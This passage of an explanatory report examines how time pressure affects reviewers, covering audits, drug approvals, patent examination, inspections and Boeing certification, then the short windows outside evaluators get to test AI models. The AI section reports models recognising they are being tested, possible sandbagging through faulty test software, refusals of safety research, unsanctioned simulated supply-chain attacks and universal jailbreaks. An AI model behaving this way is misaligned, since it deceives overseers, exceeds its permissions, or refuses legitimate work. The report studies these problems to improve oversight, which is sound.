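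Large companies faced the pressure too. *The impact of accelerated filing requirements on meeting audit report deadlines*, which covers 7,129 annual audits from 2007 to 2013, found that auditors of the largest companies finished sooner after the year's end but with fewer days to spare before the deadline. These auditors seem to have coped better with the shorter deadline, perhaps because large clients can pay for more staff and close their books faster. Smaller companies may have adapted as well, since their rate of new misstatements fell again after new rules on internal controls came into force.

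Those control rules are also the main complication. They required both management and the auditor to report on the company's controls, which added a lot of work to the same audits. They applied to years ending from mid-November 2004, so they overlap with most of the period after the deadlines changed. The first cut, which applied to years ending from December 2003, is less affected, although companies and auditors were already preparing for the extra work. The overlap also makes the recovery hard to interpret, because auditors may have got used to 75 days, or better controls may have caught errors before the auditors saw them.

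The shorter deadlines also affected exempt companies. Audit firms had to move people to the clients with shorter deadlines, and *Unexpected Consequences* found that small exempt companies waited longer for their audits if their auditor had many such clients. If those audits also got worse, comparing the two groups would understate the harm. Suppose the share of accounts with new errors rose from 10% to 14% at the companies that had to file sooner, and from 10% to 11% at exempt companies because their auditors were overstretched. The comparison would show an effect of three percentage points, when the true effect was four.

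### From a company's earnings to the quality of its audit

Researchers use "earnings quality" as an imperfect stand-in for audit quality. They can't see the auditors' working papers, so they look in the published accounts for signs of problems that an attentive auditor should have objected to.

A common method starts from the gap between profit and cash. If a company reports a profit of $10 million but its business brought in only $6 million in cash, the other $4 million consists of accruals, such as sales that customers haven't paid for yet. Most accruals are legitimate, but many depend on management's estimates. Researchers use data from the rest of the industry to predict the accruals a similar company would normally have. If the prediction is $3 million, the remaining $1 million is called "discretionary". It might reflect something unusual about the business or an optimistic estimate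 that the auditor let through.

A shorter filing deadline rushes both the client, who prepares the accounts, and the auditor, who checks them, so worse accounts could come from hurried bookkeepers even if the audit was no worse. Notre Dame's *Watkins 8-K Paper Accepted by TAR* describes evidence that deadlines can affect companies apart from any effect on auditors. Jessie Watkins studied a rule that made companies report major events sooner, in filings that normally involve no audit. Where the new deadline was likely to have constrained the company, investors disagreed more about the news and some knew more than others.

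Lambert and colleagues also surveyed 32 retired audit partners about what went wrong under the shorter deadlines. The partners pointed to settling corrections with the client and to complex valuations, such as those for pensions, derivatives and goodwill (the premium paid for an acquired business). They had trouble getting these valuations, a problem that starts with the client, and trouble evaluating them, which is part of the audit itself.

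These are important parts of an audit, yet auditors in the UK and Irish surveys said that they take shortcuts mostly where little is at stake. Both accounts could be right. An auditor with too few budgeted hours can choose what to drop, and may choose sensibly, whereas a tight deadline leaves less time for whatever arrives last, which is often the difficult valuations. If so, tight deadlines could do more damage per shortcut than tight budgets, even though the American auditors in *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure* blamed budgets more. Most of the senior auditors in that survey found deadlines more stressful than budgets.

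Beyer, Draeger and Rapley (2020), in *Audit Engagement Review*, examined the auditor's work separately from the client's by searching 1,875 audit reports for mistakes such as wrong dates, misspellings and missing required statements. The auditor writes the report, and several people on the audit team are supposed to review it. Mistakes were more common when the auditor signed closer to the filing deadline.

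A misspelling does not harm investors, but it suggests that the reviewers were not reading carefully. Companies with a faulty audit report were also more likely to make small corrections to the same accounts later, but not more likely to formally restate them, which is more serious. Beyer and colleagues also found that partners with more mistakes in their reports had more of these small corrections at other clients. This supports the rival explanation about weak auditors, since some partners seem to be careless with all their clients.

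Hansen, Glover and Seidel studied two more serious problems, restatements and letters in which SEC staff question a company's accounting. Both were more common when the auditor signed close to the deadline, on it or slightly after it than when the auditor signed more than a week before it. The biggest audit firms avoided some of the harm when they finished near the deadline, but not when they finished on it.

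Difficult clients could bias both of these studies more than the studies of the rule change. An audit usually runs late for a reason, such as missing records or an argument over a valuation, and the same trouble could lead to a restatement whether or not anyone hurried. Lambert and colleagues have the stronger design, because the SEC set the date, but the other two studies use measures closer to what an auditor does or fails to catch. Their agreement makes it more likely that lack of time damages real audits, though probably by less than a simple comparison of late and early audits suggests.

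### When pressure helps

Some pressure may improve the work. Psychologists often describe this with the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls.

A few auditing experiments fit the rising part of the curve. Choo (1995) and Glover (1997) found that auditors' judgement improved as deadline pressure rose from low to moderate. In a doctoral dissertation, Perry (2015) also found that time pressure improved judgement. A heavy workload did not, though the workload results were not consistently significant.

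Perry also tested how people handle details that sound informative but don't help answer the question. Suppose an auditor has to judge whether a customer will pay an overdue bill, and knows that the customer has missed its last three payments. The auditor may also read that the customer has 400 employees and recently moved offices. Those details probably aren't useful, but people who read them tend to give the missed payments less weight. Someone in a hurry may skip them and judge better as a result, though skipping would be harmful if the relevant fact appeared late in a long document.

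That may be why these results differ from McDaniel's. People can judge a few facts on a page better when they ignore some of them, but an auditor searching a long inventory list for errors doesn't benefit from skipping lines, because any skipped line could contain an error. Much audit work is more like searching the list than judging a few facts.

Experience also seems to affect how people respond to time pressure. Kuutila and colleagues cite an accounting study in which professionals performed better under time pressure and students performed worse. They cite another in which auditors who specialised in an industry felt less pressure than those who didn't. Experts know which details to skip, so experiments on students may overstate the harm to experienced auditors, but junior staff do much of the routine testing in a real audit.

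The largest body of research on hurried checking outside auditing is probably in software engineering, where testing often comes just before a release date. Kuutila and colleagues screened 5,414 sources and selected 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure produced more work but of lower quality, much as McDaniel found for auditors. By contrast, models used to estimate the cost of software projects mostly assume that shortening a schedule lowers productivity by increasing the total hours needed. One possible reason for the conflict is that many experiments end when the task does, before anyone has to fix the mistakes.

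The kind of pressure may matter as well as the amount. Some researchers distinguish "challenge" pressure, such as an urgent goal that the team thinks is important and can reach, from "hindrance" pressure, such as an impossible schedule or constant switching between tasks. Kuutila and colleagues mention the ground crew of Apollo 13, who worked exceptionally well under extreme time pressure. They also note that the boundary between the two is not always clear, and there is a risk of labeling the pressure only after seeing the outcome.

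### Where the harm begins

The evidence fits a curve better than a straight line. Tightening a loose schedule a little probably does no harm and may improve some judgements. As the schedule gets tighter, people work faster but miss more. Otley and Pierce found that the shortcuts auditors admit to rise steeply when time budgets become almost impossible to meet.

This curve combines studies that measured different things, including the quality of judgements, the number of errors found and auditors' own admissions. No study described here followed one group of auditors from a comfortable schedule to an impossible one while recording all three. The steep final part also relies on self-reports, so weak auditors could account for some of it, because they are more likely to find a given budget unattainable.

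Nobody knows how much time pressure it takes to cause harm, and a number of days would be the wrong way to measure it. The cut from 90 to 75 days seems to have hurt some audits, but Lambert and colleagues found a decline only where auditors actually lost time. The harm probably depends on how much more time the work needs than the team has, and how much of that gap the team can close by starting earlier, adding people or working late.

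A rule change the SEC proposed in May 2026 could be used to test whether more time improves audits. It would abolish the middle tier of companies and raise the $700 million threshold, giving many companies more time to file, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Companies with assets of $35 million or less would get a further 30 days. If lack of time caused the earlier decline, audits should improve at companies whose auditors use the extra days and stay the same at companies that keep filing as early as before.

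## Deadlines in drug review, patent examination and inspection

Investors rarely find out whether a particular audit opinion was wrong, because many errors in company accounts are never discovered. Mistakes by some other gatekeepers are easier to detect. If a drug regulator approves a dangerous medicine, patients fall ill and the medicine may be withdrawn. If a patent office grants a patent on an old idea, a foreign office that examines the same invention may refuse it. Researchers can use these later events to judge rushed decisions.

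### Drug approvals just before the deadline

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA accepted target dates in return. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months of the application, or within 6 months for "priority" drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law required the FDA to meet these deadlines, and it could meet them by rejecting a drug.

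The targets made a large difference to patients waiting for treatment. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

A deadline also changes when reviewers finish. Suppose that, without a deadline, they would approve ten drugs, one a month from the 6th month after application to the 15th. If they now have to finish by the 10th month, six of the ten approvals will fall in that month, and five of those six drugs will have had less scrutiny than the reviewers would have chosen.

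Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that FDA drug approvals were concentrated in the weeks before the review deadline. They also found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that got additional time.

Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved after the deadline had a better safety record than those approved just before it. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain this. Drugs that are both harder to review and more dangerous would use most of the time allowed and cause more trouble later, even if nobody rushed. But the hardest drugs should run past the deadline, so if difficulty were the only cause, the late approvals should have the worst record.

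That comparison is helpful but not decisive, because reviewers partly choose which drugs run late. They may delay a drug because of a factory inspection or a dispute about its label, neither of which is strong evidence of how dangerous the drug is. Safety withdrawals are also rare, so a few misclassified drugs can change the result. The FDA objected to the study and the researchers re-analysed their data, so the link between the deadline and later harm is best treated as contested.

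### Patent examiners who lose time when they are promoted

The evidence from patents is much stronger. In the United States, the law presumes that an invention deserves a patent, and the examiner must grant one unless they can set out a reason to refuse. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason is therefore supposed to grant the patent.

US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including reading it, searching for earlier inventions, writing to the applicant and answering the applicant's arguments. The Patent Office sets the expected hours based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the expected hours by roughly 10 to 15%, so an examiner at the top of the usual scale gets about half as long for the same application as one near the bottom.

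Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study the effect of review time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that the office resolved between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners should not be getting better inventions. The study also compared each examiner with their own earlier record, so differences in strictness between examiners can't explain the result.

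The table shows the expected hours per application in one of the most complex fields and one of the simplest. The last column shows how many percentage points higher the same examiner's grant rate was at each grade than at GS-7.

| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Change in grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +3.8 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +7.7 |
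| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +11.5 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +14.8 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.8 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | +18.6 |

The rise of 18.6 points is large relative to the office's overall grant rate of 68%. The estimate falls to 10.3 points in an analysis that separates the effect of grade from that of years in the job.

Examiners also seem to have done less of the work that takes longest. An examiner can refuse a patent as not new by finding one earlier document that describes the whole invention, but refusing it as obvious often means combining several. For a walking stick with a built-in torch, for instance, the examiner might find one document about walking sticks and another about torches, then argue that any competent designer would have put them together. As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14, obviousness fell by 5 percentage points as a share of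 their grounds for refusal. Among the patents they granted, the share of cited earlier work that they had found themselves, rather than received from the applicant, fell by about the same amount.

Examiners' grant rates jumped at each promotion, then eventually drifted back down while they stayed at the same grade. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for about nine years granted patents at a rate more than 5 percentage points lower than when they arrived. If the experience or higher pay that comes with promotion made examiners more lenient, grant rates should have kept rising within each grade, because both keep increasing. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better refusals, until the next promotion takes away some of the time they need.

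Lighter supervision is a more serious rival explanation. At the last two promotions in the table, examiners gain the right to sign first some and then all of their decisions without a senior colleague's review, and they may try less hard when nobody checks their work. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in review, but supervisors may still have checked work less closely after those promotions.

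The fall in obviousness refusals could come from either time pressure or lighter supervision, since a lazy examiner would also drop the most laborious task. The drift back down is better evidence for time pressure, because supervision could explain it only if supervisors relaxed at the moment of promotion and then slowly became stricter again, which seems unlikely.

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the higher grant rate was an improvement, since examiners might previously have refused too many good applications. They looked at 172,103 American patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than patents the same examiners had granted at GS-7.

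That drop is an average over all the patents, most of which the examiner would have granted anyway, so it understates how much less often the foreign offices would accept the extra ones. Suppose an examiner at GS-7 grants 55 of every 100 applications, and the foreign offices would accept 26 of them, or 47%. At GS-14 the examiner grants 74, and the foreign offices would accept 30, or about 41%. The foreign offices would accept only 4 of the 19 extra patents.

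Foreign decisions are an imperfect check, because a patent that fails in Japan may still be valid in the United States. But later challenges in the United States show the same pattern, according to a review of the research at Jotwell. The review also notes that applications refused by examiners short of time are no more likely to be appealed. So most of the mistakes seem to be wrongful approvals, as the legal presumption would suggest.

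Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner, the patent office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. With a fixed budget, it would also process fewer applications, and inventors would wait longer. According to one estimate described in Jotwell, extra examination time would cost about $660 million a year but save more than $900 million in legal and application costs.

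The patent evidence is about time budget pressure. An application can wait in the queue for years, but the examiner has few hours to spend on it. Examiners also face some calendar pressure, because the patent office strongly encourages them to meet a quota every two weeks, but they can spend longer on one application and make up the time on another. An auditor with a tight budget for a single client has less room to do that.

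### Restaurant inspections late in the day

Food inspectors' working conditions change over a single day, far more often than patent examiners' hours, which change only a few times in a career. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) studied thousands of food-safety inspections to see whether scheduling affected how strict inspectors were.

Food safety inspectors cited about 3.2% fewer violations with each successive visit in a day, according to *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants as the day goes on*, The Counter's account of a study. At that rate, a group of restaurants that would get 100 citations if each were the first visit of the day would get about 91 if each were the fourth. Inspectors also cited 5.1% fewer violations on visits that might make them work past the end of their shift.

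The two figures probably reflect different causes. An inspector on a fourth visit may be tired even with hours left in the day. An inspector who arrives at a kitchen at half past five may be alert but want to go home, and every violation they find means more to write up. The second case is closer to deadline pressure, although the deadline is partly self-imposed, since inspectors could stay late.

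Neither effect is large compared with the one on patent examiners. Violation counts also leave out whatever an inspector missed, so a kitchen cited for two violations may have others that the inspector was too tired to look for.

Schedules can also bias inspectors who have plenty of time. Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a kitchen with worse hygiene, possibly because the earlier visit had made them more alert. Longer visits would not necessarily correct this bias, but reordering the visits would change which kitchens get the stricter inspections.

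### Pressure on Boeing's safety representatives

Some of the people who approve an aircraft work for its manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, relies on employees of Boeing and other companies to do part of the checking on its behalf. Boeing pays its employees who do this work, whom it calls authorised representatives, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

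More than 520 Boeing representatives took part in a company survey in November 2016, at the height of the work to certify the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people, and a whistleblower gave the survey to Congress. In its final report on the aircraft, the House Transportation Committee says that 39% of respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure, and that four-fifths of those had experienced it more than once. DeFazio and Larsen (2019), who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee respectively, wrote in a letter to colleagues that 29% of respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

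The survey doesn't isolate the effect of deadlines. Respondents mentioned schedule pressure and heavy workloads in their comments, but these were among eight issues they listed, including confusion over whether a person was acting as the FAA's representative or as Boeing's own technical expert. Boeing was racing to bring the MAX to market, but the survey covered people working on a range of airliners, as Bloomberg noted, so the 39% isn't a figure for the MAX alone.

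The pressure on all the respondents came through the company that employed them. The schedule was part of this pressure, because managers had their own reasons to care about dates. The chief project engineer of the MAX, for example, received a bonus in Boeing shares partly for helping to keep the programme on schedule. But a representative who fears for their career may approve a doubtful design even when the deadline is months away. The committee discusses undue influence on representatives separately from production pressure in the factory.

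Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of surveyed employees understood how to report undue pressure. Knowing how to report it would be of little help if many of them were afraid to do so. Boeing's slides about the survey, printed in a House Transportation Committee hearing record (2020), set out plans to define undue pressure more clearly, let anyone raise a concern, and improve how those concerns reached senior staff, but included no plan to give representatives more time.

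In another FAA survey in 2021, 35% of the Boeing employees interviewed still raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviación al Día (2021). This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 39% because it concerns a different question.

Moving the checks outside the company would not remove all of the pressure. *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers* describes a survey in which FAA staff said that they too faced pressure from aircraft makers and feared retribution from their bosses if they raised too many safety concerns. One employee said that companies warn they will lose money if the FAA doesn't certify an aircraft quickly enough. In that situation, the company uses the deadline to argue for approval.

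These surveys record what people felt and don't measure how many unsafe designs passed review because of pressure. They are better evidence that companies seeking approval put pressure on their reviewers than that the pressure changed particular decisions.

### Telling three effects apart

A hurried drug reviewer, patent examiner or inspector may have less time per case, may be one of many people rushing to decide before a deadline, or may be facing a company that wants approval. These pressures often occur together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

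Patent examiners are the clearest example of reviewers who have too little time per case. They don't work for the inventor, and product launches don't usually depend on their decisions. More paid hours per case would help them, but a later due date would do little because applications already wait for years.

Bunching depends on when the deadline falls. If the FDA in the earlier example had 12 months instead of 10, reviewers would rush three of the ten drugs instead of five, but four approvals would still come in the final month. Each drug has its own deadline, so reviewers may not have to finish them all in the same week. Auditors are worse off because many of their clients' accounts are due at about the same time, and the same staff may have to work on several of them.

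Extra time might help a Boeing representative gather the evidence to refuse an approval, or it might only give managers longer to argue for it. Protection from retaliation would address the fear that 29% of respondents reported, regardless of the schedule. A study that counts bad approvals before and after a deadline changes can't separate these effects unless it also records the hours spent on each case and who asked for a decision.

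## How long outside evaluators get with AI models

When evaluators or developers publish the length of an outside assessment, it is usually between three days and three weeks. The table lists the clearest cases since September 2024. All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days described as appropriate for most tests in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

The rows on Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and the last two rows come from OpenAI and SecureBio. The other rows come from miclchen, who had an AI model do the research and then spot-checked the results, so a few details may be wrong.

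| Model and release | Evaluator | Length | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | First access to end of testing |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
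| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Length of the work, according to OpenAI and METR respectively |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Length of the evaluation |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Under 1 week | Time to evaluate |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Length of the evaluation |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Length of testing |
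| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Testing window |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Length of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Testing window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | First to last day of testing |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Time to test |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days | First access to final report |

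Outside evaluators seem to have had more time with some older models, though the reported figures don't show exactly how long any one evaluator had. According to miclchen, Google DeepMind gave outside testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, and OpenAI's red teamers began work on GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch that May. Some of those red teamers may have had only a few days.

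### Access time, working time and calendar time

The lengths in the table measure different things. Access time is how long evaluators can use the model. Working time is how long they spend on the assessment. Calendar time is the whole assessment window, though in some accounts it runs until the model's release.

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, after three weeks of evaluation. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Both "a three-week assessment" and "four weeks of notice before release" would be accurate descriptions. miclchen could not establish whether METR still had access in the week before release.

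Some of the differences in length come from whether weekends are counted. AISI spent eight days on Claude Opus 4.5, but that period began on a Thursday and included a weekend, so it contained about six working days. AISI spent three working days on Claude Opus 4.6, about half as many. Weekends may also explain why OpenAI and METR gave different lengths for o3 and o4-mini, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

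Evaluators may not have full use of the model for the whole period either, as with Apollo and GPT-6 Astra. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red teaming, so people may have spent less than half the week probing the model by hand. Some access may also come too late to affect the release. GPT-4o's red teamers continued their work until late June 2024, more than a month after the launch.

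None of these figures gives staff hours, and a three-day assessment by ten people could involve more work than a two-week assessment by two.

### Whether the windows are getting shorter

The published figures don't show a clear trend. Each organisation runs different tests, so the safest comparisons are between one evaluator's assessments of the same developer's models. METR had between 6 and 12 days with OpenAI's models in September 2024, three weeks with GPT-5, and then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time with Anthropic's models went from under a week to eight days, then to three working days, all within five months.

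SecureBio's time with OpenAI's models grew from 8 days in April 2026 to 18 in November. The November figure includes the time up to the final report, while the April figure covers only testing, so the real increase may be smaller. The two shortest periods in the table and one of the longest are all from 2026.

Selective disclosure makes any trend harder to judge. miclchen lists only cases with a specific or approximate length, and warns that many other models had outside testing of unknown duration. If ten evaluators get 14 days each and ten others get 3 days each in both 2025 and 2026, but only the first group publishes its figures in 2025 and only the second in 2026, the public record will show a fall from 14 days to 3 even though evaluators got the same amount of time in both years.

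Reported testing periods could be biased in either direction, because evaluators who felt rushed have a reason to state the length as a caveat, and developers that allowed plenty of time have a reason to mention it. A list of testing periods also leaves out evaluators who got no access, as happened to AISI with Claude Mythos 5.1.

### What evaluators left undone

Evaluators sometimes suggest that they wanted more time without saying how they would have used it. METR wrote that it did its work on o3 and o4-mini "over only three weeks". AISI's summary of its Claude Opus 4.6 tests, which Anthropic included in the system card, was more specific about what the tests did not cover.

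AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally, and found no sabotage. It cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and had not looked at other ways the model might cause harm. The model might also sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

AISI had only three days, but it didn't blame these gaps on the short time. More time would have let it try more scenarios and look for other kinds of harm. It would have helped less with a model that waits for a safe opportunity to misbehave, because a test may never provide one.

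In other cases evaluators keep working after the release, as AISI did on GPT-6 Astra's simulated hacking. Its account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), came out 25 days after the date on OpenAI's system card. AISI reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

### Why Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

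Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. Apollo therefore had at most eight working days with the second checkpoint before release, and miclchen reports that Apollo indicated it had less time than these dates suggest.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it might be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Suppose a tester gives a model confidential files and an easy way to leak them, and the model doesn't leak them. It may be trustworthy, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. To find out which, the tester needs a different experiment, such as a scenario that the model can't distinguish from real work, because repeating the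 same test can't separate the two explanations.

Apollo gave no formal assessment because it concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. Apollo also helped write the statement in Anthropic's system card that readers should not treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

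Apollo openly left the work unfinished rather than signing off prematurely, so readers could see that part of the outside testing was missing.

Lack of time was only part of the problem, since Apollo might have finished in the same number of days if the model had shown less suspicion that it was being tested. More time might not have been enough either. Anthropic's staff tested the model while suppressing its internal representations of being evaluated, which outside evaluators can't do without access to the model's internals.

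AISI reported findings on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, after three working days. In its tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier models. This seems to conflict with Apollo's experience, but the two organisations used different tests and may have had different checkpoints.

A low rate of mentions is also weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the tests. When AISI showed Claude Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which one was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The earlier models scored 62% and 72%. So AISI had much the same problem as Apollo, and listed it as a limitation.

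AISI could still draw useful conclusions because it had results from earlier models on the same tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. That is a large change in behaviour, but it can't establish how Claude Opus 4.6 would behave if it were sure that nobody was testing it.

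### What Anthropic says about haste

Anthropic has acknowledged that it sometimes rushes outside evaluators. According to miclchen, it described its arrangement for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround". After Apollo's inconclusive work on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it was still interested in outside testing and in working with others on the problem of models recognising when they are being tested.

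The short outside assessments were also a small part of the testing. Anthropic called its safety evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 the most comprehensive it had attempted. Its staff tested several checkpoints during training and used the highest score from any of them to judge whether the model had dangerous abilities. This is a reasonable response to a claim that nobody tested the model properly, but it doesn't address the concern about outside evaluators, whose purpose is to check the developer's conclusions independently.

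Anthropic's own staff were short of time too. In the system card's discussion of "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested the model and to analyse the results. If a fault in that software stopped a hacking test too early, the model would look less capable than it is. A model that was hiding its abilities could leave the fault in place when asked to find it, and hurried staff might accept the code without fully understanding it.

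Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk with Claude Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals. This reasoning is partly circular, since some of the evidence may have passed through software that the model helped repair. Anthropic also argued that its current training methods are unlikely to produce such goals, and that argument doesn't depend on the test software in the same way. It expected the problem to grow as models become more capable and schedules stay tight.

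Anthropic did not run 3 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a public benchmark, because of "infrastructural and timing constraints". The omission probably made little difference. The model succeeded in 93% of attempts at the other 37 challenges. If it had failed every attempt at the missing three, its average would still have been 86%, above the 79% that Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 4.5.

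In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the Substack writer thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that the company's process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably reach the right answer for Claude Opus 5.

### Reviews without a launch date

Some outside assessments don't have to finish before a model's release. Anthropic planned to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 shortly after launching the model, and METR (2026) reviewed that report. METR examined the version of 11 February and a revised version it received on 3 March, so it could compare the two, and it expected Anthropic to update the public version. It published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release and too late to affect the launch.

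METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR says the assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. That is longer than any period in the table, but it averages only a week per company if METR assessed them one at a time.

An assessment can be limited even when no launch is approaching. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The researchers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

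Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Apollo had been able to test Claude Opus 4.6 but didn't have time to build the experiments it needed. Jurkovic and colleagues had only a document. They could check whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but more weeks would not have let them run the monitoring systems to see whether they worked as described.

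METR had much more access when it examined another part of the same risk report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

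Despite its greater access, METR could not show the public everything it had seen. In METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Both documents came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models reviewed, so the finding about the threshold was too late to change how Anthropic used those models over the summer.

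## What a short assessment can miss

When evaluators find nothing alarming in a model, the model may be safe, or they may not have had time to find the problem. The result is more reassuring if the tests were likely to expose a real problem. Halving the length of an assessment can cut that likelihood by more than half.

### Why half the time gives less than half the testing

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work that goes into estimating a model's time horizon. For an unreleased model, METR first sets up secure access and debugs any unfamiliar behaviour in the connection to the developer's servers. It then tries the model on a small practice set of tasks to choose the scaffolding and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability.

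METR then launches six runs on each task in the main set, about 1,000 in all. These should take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its software breaks or a task is faulty. Afterwards, several people check any runs in which the model may have cheated. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

The early steps take about as long in a short assessment as in a long one. If they take three days, halving the window from 10 days to five cuts the time left for testing from seven days to two, a 71% reduction.

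Evaluators who are short of time also have to choose what to drop. With three weeks or less, they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolding for the particular model or re-run tests that failed, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). This is a judgement based on published evaluations and discussions with experts, not a measurement. It is plausible because an assessment can still produce a score without these steps, just as it can if nobody reads the transcripts or follows up surprising results.

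### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how losing days of testing could make evaluators less likely to find a serious flaw. Suppose a model has one such flaw, and evaluators who haven't found it yet have the same chance of finding it each day. Their chance of finding it within t days of effective testing is 1 − exp(−t/τ), where τ is the average number of days needed to find it.

The table assumes that τ is 10 days and that setup takes three. Both numbers are invented for illustration, since no known study has measured them for AI assessments. The last column assumes that doubling the number of productive staff doubles the testing done per day but does not shorten setup.

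| Window | Days left for testing | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance with twice the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2 | 18% | 33% |
| 10 days | 7 | 50% | 75% |
| 20 days | 17 | 82% | 97% |

These figures also determine how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has such a flaw. That estimate should fall to about 15% if a 20-day assessment finds nothing, but only to 45% if a 5-day assessment finds nothing.

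### Easy flaws and hard flaws

The formula assumes a constant rate of discovery, but some flaws are much harder to find than others. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the safeguards of two models released six months apart by how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. The expert needed 10 minutes for the first model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours for the second. AISI was able to break the safeguards of every system it had tested, but an evaluator who stopped after an hour would probably have found only the first model's jailbreak.

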